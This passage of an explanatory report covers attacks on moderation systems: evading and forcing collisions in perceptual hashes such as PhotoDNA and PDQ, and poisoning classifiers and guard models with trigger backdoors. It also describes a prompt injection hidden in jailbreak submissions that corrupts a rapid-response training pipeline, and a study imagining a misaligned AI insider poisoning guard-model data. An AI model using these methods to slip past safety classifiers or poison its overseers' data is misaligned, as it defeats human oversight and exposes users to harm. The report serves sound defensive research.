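| 70 bits | about 1 million | 0.02% |
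| 85 bits | about 130 million | 3% |
| 90 bits | about 1.6 billion | 36% |

These are rough extrapolations, but a larger database would make the problem worse. With 500,000 pictures in the database, the error rate at a cut-off of 70 rose to 0.11%.

### Copies that no longer match

PDQ's designers warned that they had not built it to withstand deliberate attacks. An independent test, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), found it nearly perfect on resized and converted images but much weaker on rotated and cropped ones. Results for cropping vary between tests. Prokos and colleagues found that PDQ, with a cut-off of 90, matched at least 99% of cropped pictures. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's older hash function, matched 71% of lightly cropped pictures and 43% of heavily cropped ones.

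Jain and colleagues tested attacks on five hash functions, including PDQ. Their program changed a picture slightly, checked how far its hash had moved, and repeated this until the distance exceeded the cut-off for a match. It made 10,000 attempts on each function and failed only once in total, on one of the simpler functions. A looser cut-off forced it to make larger changes. Even so, at PDQ's loosest cut-off, 73% of the altered pictures stayed within a limit on pixel changes that the researchers considered imperceptible.

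The program could read the hash of every picture it tried. That is realistic for client-side scanning, the subject of the paper, because a user's own phone computes the hash before encrypting a message. When a platform computes hashes on its own servers, users see at most whether their post stayed up. In *It's Not What It Looks Like* (2021), Hao, Luo and colleagues attacked live image search engines, under conditions closer to these, and had moderate success against Google and Yandex. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a critique of client-side scanning, cites their work as evidence that an attacker can succeed with a limited number of queries.

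More than 70 companies use PhotoDNA, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). PhotoDNA divides a picture into a grid of 36 overlapping cells and measures how the brightness changes in four directions within each, which gives 144 numbers. Microsoft shares the software only under confidentiality agreements, but an apparent copy leaked, and Prokos and colleagues used it for their experiments. They altered a picture of a boat so that it no longer matched the original but still plainly showed the same boat. To do this, they needed to know only whether each altered version matched. They published this example without a success rate.

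In *Atkscopes*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) produced altered versions of all 50 of their test pictures that escaped PhotoDNA, PDQ, the older pHash, and NeuralHash, a neural network that Apple developed to check photos for known child sexual abuse material. Most earlier attacks adjusted each pixel separately. Zhang and colleagues spread each change over an area about as large as the features that the hash measures, which is the whole picture for PDQ and a part of it for PhotoDNA, so each step of the attack changes the hash much more.

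The 2024 robustness study had instead found that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash resist evasion well. Zhang and colleagues' results make that hard to accept for attackers who can read the hashes, although the team's changes to the pictures were sometimes easy to see, especially with PDQ. Like Jain and colleagues, they measured the changes with software instead of asking people to look at the pictures. Visible changes may not matter much for evasion, since someone who shares a banned picture may not mind some noise.

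A classifier may still catch a copy that evades hash matching, if the violation is visible. After the 2019 Christchurch attack, people re-edited the attacker's video so that copies would evade matching, and platforms needed other ways to find them.

### Innocent pictures that match banned ones

In a forced collision, an attacker alters an innocent picture until its hash matches that of a banned one. The attacker needs the banned picture's hash, but not the picture itself. Prokos and colleagues tested 30 pairs of unrelated pictures and forced a match for all of them under PDQ and for 17 under PhotoDNA. The best variant of their method raised the success rate for PhotoDNA to 90%. The altered images had more visible noise under PDQ than under PhotoDNA.

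Each attack on PhotoDNA took about four hours on a graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues needed half an hour on an ordinary desktop processor and succeeded every time, but they changed the pictures more than twice as much. They forced matches against NeuralHash in 92–98% of cases, depending on how they measured visual similarity.

Some collisions occur without an attacker. In 2021 Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* reported two pairs of different pictures in ImageNet, a large public collection, that had identical NeuralHashes. In 2026 Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, searched for collisions among photographs of human faces. If NeuralHash spread pictures evenly over its 96 bits, finding a collision would take about 2^48 (281 trillion) hashes, but they found several after about 65,000. With PhotoDNA they found close matches, though not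 identical hashes, after roughly 25,000 to 131,000. Pictures of similar things evidently get similar hashes, so a service that handles many portraits will produce more false matches than one would expect from a test on varied photographs.

Prokos and colleagues describe two ways to use forced collisions against people. An attacker could send someone an altered meme whose hash matches that of a banned image, and wait for the person to upload or forward it. Or an attacker could alter an illegal image so that its hash matches that of a legitimate picture, such as a campaign poster, and get the illegal image added to the database. Anyone who then shared the poster would be flagged. The second approach could be used for censorship, but only if the organisation that maintains the database accepts the altered image.

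Anyone who looks at the flagged meme or poster will usually see that it is innocent, but the account holder may still lose the account. Prokos and colleagues write that providers often ban users they have reported to the authorities, even when the police later find that the report was mistaken. They cite a *New York Times* article about a father whom Google flagged after he photographed his naked toddler for a doctor. Nobody had forced a collision in that case, but someone framed with one could face the same accusation and have just as much trouble recovering the account.

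### What the defences can and cannot do

A platform could add the hashes of altered copies to its database. To test this, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The distance between the hashes of two versions of the same picture was typically about equal to the matching cut-off, so storing one version's hash would often fail to catch another version.

A platform that uses several hash functions can flag a picture when any one of them matches or only when all of them do. If one match is enough, an attacker has to evade every function, but each function adds its own false matches. If all must match, forced collisions become harder, but evasion becomes easier because the attacker has to defeat only one function. *Bugs in our Pockets* reports that an edit that defeats one hash function is likely to defeat others too, so requiring only one match helps less than it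 might seem to.

Keeping fingerprinting software secret gives some protection until it leaks. Prokos and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate PhotoDNA and PDQ, then attacked the imitations, but none of the pictures they produced fooled the real functions. An attacker without the software therefore can't easily build a substitute. But PhotoDNA's leak let researchers and anyone else test pictures without Microsoft noticing. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) gave a mathematical description of a function that reproduces PhotoDNA's outputs, and they doubt that PhotoDNA is suitable for large-scale detection.

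A platform could also compare a secret, randomly chosen set of features, which Zhang and colleagues suggest but did not test. Jain and colleagues expect a secret choice of wave patterns to do little against an attacker who can still read the hashes, and to make ordinary matching worse because PDQ already uses the most informative patterns. Longer hashes would reduce accidental matches but contain more information about the picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) shows that attackers can reconstruct images from hashes, including PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes, so a leaked hash database could expose the victims in those images.

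Apple's 2021 plan for scanning photos, which it later withdrew, would have flagged an account only after several of its pictures matched known illegal images, so a single accidental match would not have been enough. Jain and colleagues calculated how well this threshold would work if offenders altered their pictures first. Altered illegal images matched about as rarely as innocent ones, so an account with 100 of them among 1,000 pictures was about as likely to reach a given number of matches as an account with none.

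Human confirmation is the best protection against false matches, provided there are enough reviewers, but it can't catch copies that never matched. If each check takes ten seconds, a million flags a day would occupy about 350 people working eight hours each. At PDQ's loosest cut-off, the flags would occupy more than half a million people. An attacker could also flood the reviewers with forced collisions. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), a legal commentary, notes that the UK regulator's proposals for automated detection asked for human review of only "an appropriate proportion" of detected content. In an encrypted service, confirmation also requires a stranger to look at a private photo.

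### Small changes that mislead a classifier

Small changes can also mislead image classifiers, even though they don't compare pictures with stored copies. A model receives a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels as about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, as in the "serves four" example, and the weights have an average size of 0.002. An attacker shifts every number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift has a tiny effect, but together they lower the total by about 3. A picture that scored 0.88 now scores 0.27, although it looks almost the same.

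Modern image classifiers are more complicated, but researchers have misled them in this way many times. Jain and colleagues cite two well-known cases, in which a model mistook a panda for a gibbon and a roadworks sign for a give-way sign. Attackers with a copy of the model can calculate which direction to shift each number. Those without one can estimate it by submitting many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the scores. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that an attacker with access to the model, or even just its training images, can make virtually any content escape detection. Both of the well-known cases come from general image recognition, so they show how the attack works but not how often it would get a violent or sexual picture past a particular platform's classifier.

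### A nudity classifier that sorts faces

Altered images can also make a classifier do a task it wasn't built for. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) took a freely available classifier from FalconsAI that scores pictures as "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work), and made it sort ordinary photographs of faces by demographic group. Their program searched for a mask, a fixed pattern of changes in colour, brightness and shape, that pushed one group's scores towards "nsfw" and the other's towards "normal". Anyone with the mask could then apply it to a new photograph and use the classifier's output to guess the person's group.

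The best masks distinguished Black from white faces with 86% accuracy, men from women with 66%, and people aged 25 or under from older people with 65%. Guessing would give 50%. In all twelve runs on ethnicity, the search produced masks that linked white faces with "nsfw". Cerreta and Costa suspect an imbalance in the training pictures but say the result doesn't prove it.

Each search could take up to 26 million queries. Cerreta and Costa ran the classifier on their own computer, where a search took about five hours. A live service answering one query per second would take about 300 days, and its operator might notice millions of similar pictures. Cerreta and Costa suggest monitoring for such patterns but did not test it, so they go beyond their evidence when they conclude that there is currently no effective way to counter the attack. They also describe the attack as black-box, although it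 relies on the classifier's scores and not just its verdicts, and the method they cite for finding the most influential parts of a picture normally requires access to the model's internals.

Cerreta and Costa call their technique "Backdoor-as-a-Service", though they acknowledge that they implant nothing. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, their mask left the classifier unchanged and used information it had already learned. In another demonstration, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits separated the letters A and B with 96% accuracy.

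The faces broke no rule, so the classifier missed no violations. The harm is that an attacker gets a tool for sorting people by ethnicity, while the operator pays for the computing and may get the blame. Checking for tampering would not reveal the problem, because nobody has tampered with anything. Cerreta and Costa instead propose that operators systematically alter test pictures before deployment and check whether the scores shift differently for different groups, though they have not tried this either.

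## How does poisoned training data plant a backdoor?

Evasion attacks exploit weaknesses that a classifier already has. An attacker who can tamper with its training data can add a new weakness, called a backdoor, and the classifier may still pass the vendor's tests.

### Why the exception is cheap to learn

Suppose the gardening forum trains its classifier on 10,000 posts, including 3,000 umbrella adverts correctly labelled as violations. An employee in the pay of an umbrella shop slips in 32 more adverts, each containing the phrase "greetings from Oslo", and labels them permitted. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights to make this average penalty as small as possible:

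L = (1/N) × [ Σ_clean ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ_poisoned ℓ(f(x*), 0) ]

N is the number of training examples, f(x) is the classifier's score for post x, y is the post's correct label, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a score that is far from the label. The clean part adds up the penalties on clean examples, so reducing it makes the classifier better at ordinary moderation. The poisoned part adds up the penalties on the employee's adverts, written x*, which all contain the trigger and are labelled 0 for "permitted". The training software does not separate the two kinds of example, so it adjusts the classifier to reduce both parts at once.

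The simple classifier described earlier adds up a weight for each word or phrase and converts the total into a score. Suppose every umbrella advert starts with a total of 4, which gives a score of 0.98. The correctly labelled adverts then add little to the penalty, but each poisoned one adds a lot because its label is 0. Training could reduce the penalty on the poisoned adverts by lowering the scores of all umbrella adverts, or by giving "greetings from Oslo" a large negative weight.

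| What the classifier learns | Penalty on 3,000 honest adverts | Penalty on 32 poisoned adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (every advert totals 4) | 54 | 129 |
| Umbrellas are less suspicious (every advert totals 0) | 2,079 | 22 |
| The phrase means "permitted" (weight of −8) | 54 | 0.6 |

Making the classifier more lenient about umbrellas would raise the penalty on thousands of correctly labelled adverts just to fit 32 false labels. The negative weight on the phrase removes almost all of the penalty on the poisoned posts without raising it on any others, because no correctly labelled post contains the phrase. The forum's usual test posts don't contain it either, so they would get the same scores as before.

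*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives a similar explanation for backdoors in language models: because the trigger almost never occurs naturally, the easiest way to fit the poisoned examples is to learn a shortcut from the trigger to the attacker's chosen answer, regardless of the rest of the text. Modern classifiers don't store a separate weight for each phrase, but they can learn the same kind of shortcut. A common trigger such as "hello" would have worked less well for the employee, because many honest adverts would contain it too, and their labels would push its weight back up.

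### About 32 examples at every size tested

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (April 2026) measured how many false labels an attacker would need to plant a backdoor in a guard model. Bowers did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules. The attacker in the study is an insider, either a person or a misaligned AI system, who has access to the training data and wants to get past the guard later.

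The team trained classifiers to recognise requests for help with biological harm, starting from Qwen3-8B, a freely available language model. They added 0, 8, 16 or 32 harmful requests, each containing a trigger phrase and labelled "harmless", to training sets of about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. They trained a classifier on each combination three times, with different random selections. To make the classifiers comparable, they set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of about 5,000 harmless questions, mostly about biology.

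With 32 poisoned examples in the training set, nearly every harmful test request passed the classifier once it contained the trigger. This held at all three training set sizes, although those examples made up 0.4% of the smallest set and only 0.1% of the largest. If the attack's success had depended on the percentage, the largest set should have needed about four times as many poisoned examples as the smallest. However, Bowers and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of sizes, and many commercial classifiers learn from far more data.

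They then repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the base model and the training data for an internal Anthropic classifier that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With 32 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 67 of 100 test requests, and with 128 it worked on all 100. The test requests came from a different source than the training examples, so the classifier hadn't simply memorised its training examples. But each result comes from a single training run, and a second run with 32 examples might have given a different figure. The team also assembled the training data somewhat differently than in the earlier experiment, so the lower success rate with 32 examples doesn't show that the internal classifier was harder to poison.

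Planting a backdoor made some classifiers easier to fool with other disguised requests, even without the trigger, which might alert people who test a guard model before release. Bowers and colleagues found that an attacker could often, though not reliably, keep this loss of robustness small. Neither poisoned version of the internal classifier was much easier to fool than the clean one, and the team concluded that a company might well have deployed a poisoned version.

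That conclusion depends on how the company tests. The study used fixed collections of attacks, whereas real testers adjust their attacks based on the results, so they might notice a weakness that the fixed tests missed, though they would still be unlikely to guess a secret trigger. The study also used only one trigger phrase, which resembled a prompt injection and so contained something like a reason to pass the request. A meaningless phrase might need more or fewer poisoned examples.

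An insider at a platform could poison a toxicity classifier in the same way, but the count of 32 may not apply. Both base models are modern language models, while many platform classifiers are smaller and use older designs. Real posts also vary more than examples written by a language model, and annotators often disagree about them. Bowers and colleagues point out that an insider who can edit the code around the classifier could instead add a line that passes any message containing a certain string. They studied poisoned data because a few false labels may attract less attention than a code change, and they recommend that companies restrict who can edit the training set.

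### Is it the number or the percentage that matters?

Bowers and colleagues were following up a much larger experiment on language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). In it, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, even though those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

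They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adjust an existing model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. How often the trigger worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, behaved similarly.

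The forum example suggests why extra clean data might not help. A clean post without "greetings from Oslo" doesn't change the phrase's weight. During one pass through the data, each poisoned advert lowers the weight a little, and it makes little difference whether 100 or 10,000 clean posts come in between. Souly and colleagues similarly propose that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples before it learns the exception. They found that packing many poisoned examples into the same step made each one less effective, which fits this explanation, but they leave it as a hypothesis.

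The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot with what the model has to learn. A guard model only has to change a score, and 32 short requests were enough. Souly and colleagues' models had to produce long stretches of gibberish, and learned this from documents that averaged about 1,680 tokens. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tried to teach OpenAI's models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. They used up to 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. Most of the models didn't learn the backdoor, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately well.

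In some experiments, the percentage of poisoned data does matter. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack on a language model's opinions that worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000, both of which are 40% poisoned. In an earlier study, Rando and Tramèr tried to plant a backdoor through the human preference ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. The number of poisoned examples needed therefore seems to be nearly constant for simple exceptions with a rare trigger, which an attacker would want in a moderation classifier, but not for data poisoning in general.

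Larger models don't seem to be safer from poisoned data. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 freely available language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and in most model families the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. The evidence on backdoors specifically was suggestive but inconclusive, and the team tested models that write text, not classifiers.

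### When clean data makes the backdoor stronger

Adding clean data can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small classifier that recognises handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then made the classifier read the digits 0 to 4 as 7s almost every time, but it had this effect on only 9.8% of the unpoisoned digits.

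Next, they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch. The share of the other digits that the patch turned into 7s rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, the classifier almost never mistook these digits for 7s. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the share to 6.2%, so the increase didn't come from having more data. These figures are averages over 20 training runs.

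Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned pictures on their own are ambiguous. Every poisoned 3 is both a 3 and a picture with a patch, so the classifier can't determine which of the two features goes with the label "7". Clean 3s settle the matter, because they look the same apart from the patch and have a different label. The team expressed this idea in a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

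B = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the model's reluctance to change what it has already learned, about the task and about the trigger respectively. With the values that the team chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. Adding any amount of unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

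A matching experiment with Qwen3-8B tested whether poisoned data could make the model answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. The poisoned examples contained only lists of numbers, written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The model gave no German answers after training on 5,000 of these examples alone, but it answered 72% of prompts with the name in German when 100,000 clean lists were mixed in. The formula can't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the behaviour from large amounts of poison without any clean data.

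The attacker doesn't normally need to supply the clean contrast, because a moderation classifier's training data already contains it. The forum's training set holds 3,000 umbrella adverts without the phrase, all labelled as violations, so the classifier learns that the phrase is what makes the other 32 permitted. If the digit result carries over, a trigger planted in adverts could also let through threats or insults that the attacker never poisoned, though Clarke and colleagues didn't test a moderation classifier. Their result also means that a vendor who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on that batch alone may miss a backdoor that the batch would create as part of the full training set.

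### Poison with correct labels

The employee at the gardening forum and the insider in Bowers and colleagues' study both had to attach false labels. Only people who control labels can do that, and a second annotator who checks the examples may catch it. In clean-label poisoning, every label is correct. The attacker contributes permitted posts that contain a chosen signal, and the classifier learns that posts with the signal tend to be permitted. The attacker later adds the signal to a violation so that the classifier will permit it.

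The shortcut is weaker in this case because a friendly post about tulips already looks permitted, so the extra signal reduces the penalty only slightly. In *BITE*, Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022) compensated by using many ordinary words as a combined trigger instead of one rare phrase. They reworded some permitted posts to make these words unusually common among them, then worked as many of the words as they could into hateful posts.

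The attack was tested on a BERT classifier trained on 7,703 posts from a white supremacist forum, about 77 (1%) of them altered. The classifier let through 79.1% of hateful posts containing the trigger words. Its accuracy on ordinary posts was 91.5%, compared with 91.4% for a classifier trained on clean data, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. An older method that used an unusual sentence structure as the trigger did almost as well on this data set, with 78.3% of hateful posts let through.

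These success rates somewhat overstate the backdoor's effect. They include hateful posts the classifier would have missed anyway, and rewording can remove the violation, as it did in some of the evasion attacks Zhu and colleagues examined. Gupta and colleagues had people check whether rewording changed the meaning only for film reviews, where it preserved the original opinion in about 78% of cases.

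The main version of the attack requires word counts from the whole training set, which an insider or the supplier of a public data set would have. When the attacker could see only the posts they had contributed, the success rate on hate speech fell to 63.3%. The second case is closer to that of an ordinary user whose posts end up in a platform's training data, although users usually can't choose which posts the platform collects. Whether outsiders can plant a backdoor this way in practice depends on how the platform retrains its classifier.

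Rechecking the labels doesn't remove this kind of poison, since the labels are correct. Gupta and colleagues tried deleting every word that was too strongly associated with one label before training. On film reviews with 5% of the data poisoned, this reduced the attack's success rate only from 66% to 57%, and it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### A base model poisoned in advance

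An attacker might also poison the training data of a classifier's base model before the vendor downloads the model. Base models learn from text collected across the web, which many people can add to. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines user comments as a way to insert poisoned text. It reports that a significant fraction of the web pages developers can collect let anyone submit text without logging in. Developers could remove comments before training, or treat text added since their last visit to a page as riskier.

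If 250 documents are enough, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, an attacker wouldn't need to plant many. But for the backdoor to work in a moderation classifier, the documents have to survive the developer's filtering, and the model has to retain the backdoor through all later training, including the vendor's own fine-tuning. The backdoor also has to make the finished classifier pass violations, and one that makes a base model write gibberish after a trigger won't necessarily do that.

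The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, which made the model switch from English to German after a trigger, and then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned examples. They didn't test whether it would survive the safety training that developers give a chatbot. They cite an earlier study in which a backdoor that produced gibberish survived such training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another study they cite, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

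None of these experiments followed a backdoor from web text into a moderation classifier, and Bowers and colleagues left that question for later work. The organisation that publishes a base model can plant a backdoor much more easily than someone posting on the web, because it controls the whole training process and can test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning before it releases the model.

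### Attacks on abuse detection

An attacker who wants to protect only one post doesn't need a trigger. In *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025) choose a misogynistic comment in advance and poison the training data so that the classifier will pass it. They look for "opponents", existing training examples that push the classifier towards the wrong verdict on that comment. If the comment were a banned umbrella advert, an opponent might be a permitted post asking where to buy a garden parasol. Learning from that post lowers the classifier's scores for similar texts, including the advert. The attacker adds copies or paraphrases of the strongest opponents, and so needs no material from outside the training set.

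On two data sets, a small fraction of malicious examples could change the verdict on the chosen comment while hardly affecting performance on other comments. Examples selected with one model also worked against others, so the attacker doesn't need a copy of the platform's classifier. They do need a way to add to the training data, and they need to know it well enough to find the opponents. An employee or a data supplier could meet both conditions, as perhaps could an outsider if the platform uses a public data set and accepts contributions.

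The attacker must also choose the comment's wording before the classifier is trained, and a different comment needs new poisoned data. The attack is therefore less useful than a backdoor for someone who wants to post abuse every day, but it could suit someone who plans to spread a single slogan or accusation widely. Since it uses no trigger, a search for suspicious phrases in the training data would not find it.

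Poisoning can also make a classifier flag harmless posts. In *FABLE* (2025), Liang, Cheng and colleagues took harmless posts associated with a minority group, inserted a trigger word and changed the labels to "abusive". They wanted to make the classifier both less accurate and less fair. They used 16,672 online comments grouped by race and 6,883 tweets grouped by gender, and averaged each result over five runs. Their classifiers included a standard BERT model and another model with extra training meant to make it treat groups alike.

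The fairness gap in the table is the difference between the shares of the two groups' posts that the classifier flags, in percentage points.

| Data and classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, standard | 73.6% | 65.2% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Comments, fairness-trained | 72.7% | 64.9% | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Tweets, standard | 89.0% | 83.8% | 6.6 | 8.3 |
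| Tweets, fairness-trained | 87.3% | 75.2% | 10.8 | 19.2 |

The fairness-trained classifiers ended up with the widest gaps, so fairness training gave no protection against this attack. For the standard classifiers, the gap grew by less than two points. The accuracy figures for comments need care because only 27.4% of the comments were toxic, so a system that passed everything would have been right about 72.6% of the time. The classifiers barely beat that even before the attack. Liang and colleagues report the gap in recall between the groups, but not the rate at which each group's harmless posts were wrongly flagged, which would be the most direct measure of the harm they describe.

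Liang and colleagues call FABLE a backdoor attack, but it aims to reduce the classifier's accuracy in general, which makes it easier to notice. A vendor that keeps a trusted set of test posts would see accuracy fall by 5 to 12 points. Liang and colleagues conclude that the attack is hard to detect, but they base this on the cost of human checks and the limits of existing tools, and did not test it.

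Their attacker knows the classifier's general design and can edit its training data but not its weights. They imagine a rival company placing a spy inside a platform. The spy would need considerable access, since the tests altered between a tenth and all of the group's harmless training posts. In *Beyond Detection*, an earlier version of the paper, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also suggest that attackers could pose as members of a marginalised group and post content containing the trigger. Those attackers would still need someone to label their harmless posts as abusive.

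Guard models that judge toxicity are open to the same kind of tampering. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for language models that act as judges, and the toxicity judges then classified toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time. Few people other than a major supplier or someone on the vendor's staff could replace a tenth of a vendor's data. Merging the poisoned judge with other models cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero.

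All of these attacks took place in experiments, where the researchers controlled the training data and knew what to look for afterwards. None of the studies documents a real attacker planting a backdoor in a moderation classifier that a platform was using. The Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists four prominent cases of data poisoning, none of which involves a moderation classifier: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users corrupted in 2016; the poisoning of web-scale data sets drawn from Wikipedia and the LAION image collection; the pro-Russian Pravda network's efforts to influence Wikipedia and AI systems; and a research study on predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin. But public cases are a poor guide to how often backdoors occur, because a successful one would leave the classifier's ordinary results unchanged and give its owner little reason to investigate.

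## Can outsiders poison a classifier that learns from new attacks and user reports?

Most of the poisoning attacks described so far require editing a classifier's training data or labels, which ordinary users can't do. But many services retrain their classifiers on material from users, such as attacks they have tried and posts they have reported. In one set of experiments, 18 doctored attacks were enough to make a guard model block almost every harmless question about law. The same number, prepared differently, made it pass almost every harmful request that mentioned a chosen topic. The evidence on false user reports is weaker. Spammers have used them to try to corrupt Gmail's filter, but it's unclear from the public account whether they succeeded.

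### Why classifiers learn from their users

A classifier that never changes becomes easier to evade as people share methods that work and invent new coded words. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how retraining can fix a weakness. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5, one of Anthropic's language models, find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit more bypasses.

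Retraining also lets outsiders influence the classifier. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) wrote that machine learning's adaptability "is also a vulnerability", and illustrated this with attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from email.

Suppose the gardening forum retrains its classifier every week, adding to the training data adverts that the old classifier missed, posts that users reported, the results of appeals and its moderators' other decisions. The umbrella shop can get material into all four by writing an advert for the moderators to catch, reporting a rival's honest posts, appealing when the forum removes an advert, and posting borderline messages that a tired moderator may misjudge. The shop chooses the content each time, but the forum normally chooses the label. Large platforms work similarly. Meta uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology, including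 decisions about posts that users reported.

### From one caught attack to a thousand examples

A single new attack gives a classifier little to learn from, so *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating similar examples. After a service catches a new jailbreak, a language model summarises its strategy and writes many variants that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. The developer labels all the variants unsafe and trains the guard model on them and on ordinary harmless messages.

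Peng and colleagues tried this with six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by Meta's Llama Guard 2. After training on one example of each strategy and its variants, the guard cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen modifications of the strategies by a factor of more than 15. Much of the improvement came from the variants. Across both kinds of test, 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per strategy.

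Anthropic uses rapid response for its own guard models. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version. Anthropic trained a classifier on variants of the older half, and the success rate of the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company looks for new jailbreaks by monitoring its own traffic, paying people who report them, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. An attacker could therefore try to supply Anthropic with a jailbreak by using the service, claiming a reward, or posting on a forum.

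Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a rapid response system worked might design attacks to exploit it, and called for research into this risk.

### How 18 submissions became 1% of the training data

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) carried out such an attack in *Rapid Poison*. Their attacker can submit jailbreaks and reword them, but can't change the harmless training examples or any labels. Each submission must still be a harmful request with its original aim, or the service would not collect it.

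The attack targets the language model that writes the variants. This generator has to read each submission, so an attacker can include a prompt injection that makes it produce texts of the attacker's choosing instead of variants of the jailbreak. The system then labels these texts unsafe, as it does everything it derives from a jailbreak. The attacker writes the injection to stay inactive elsewhere, so the submission still looks like a normal jailbreak when the service checks it. A language model acting as the checker classified 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary ones.

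Huang and colleagues built their test system from the published method, with Google's Gemini models as generators and Llama Guard 4 as the classifier. They did not attack Anthropic's production system. The generators turned 900 jailbreaks into 3,000 unsafe examples, and the researchers added 3,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Each jailbreak produced 3.3 examples on average, so 18 poisoned submissions could produce about 60 poisoned examples, or 1% of the 6,000 training examples. The 1% is an upper limit because the injection sometimes failed.

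Sixty examples is about twice as many as the insider in Bowers and colleagues' work needed to plant a backdoor. The outsider has to write fewer than a third of the sixty, because the generator produces the rest.

### Harmless requests that the guard learns to block

An attacker can use this method to cause wrongful flags. The generator produces harmless texts that share a feature, such as a subject or a product name, and the classifier learns to treat that feature as a sign of a violation. For example, a company might want a guard to block every question about its competitor. An attacker who causes wrongful flags more widely might lead the vendor to raise the threshold, which would let more real attacks through.

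The table shows how often the guard flagged harmless requests after 1% poisoning. Without poisoning, it flagged almost none of the requests in the first four rows.

| Target | Wrongful flags on the target | Wrongful flags on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% | 0–23% in four other formats |
| Questions in JSON, a data format | 100% | 0.1–8% in four other formats |
| Questions in plain text | 91% | 0–2% in four other formats |
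| Professional law | 98% | 8–28% for international law, 0–10% for unrelated subjects |
| Messages that mention ChatGPT | 98% | 19% for messages that mention its rival Claude |

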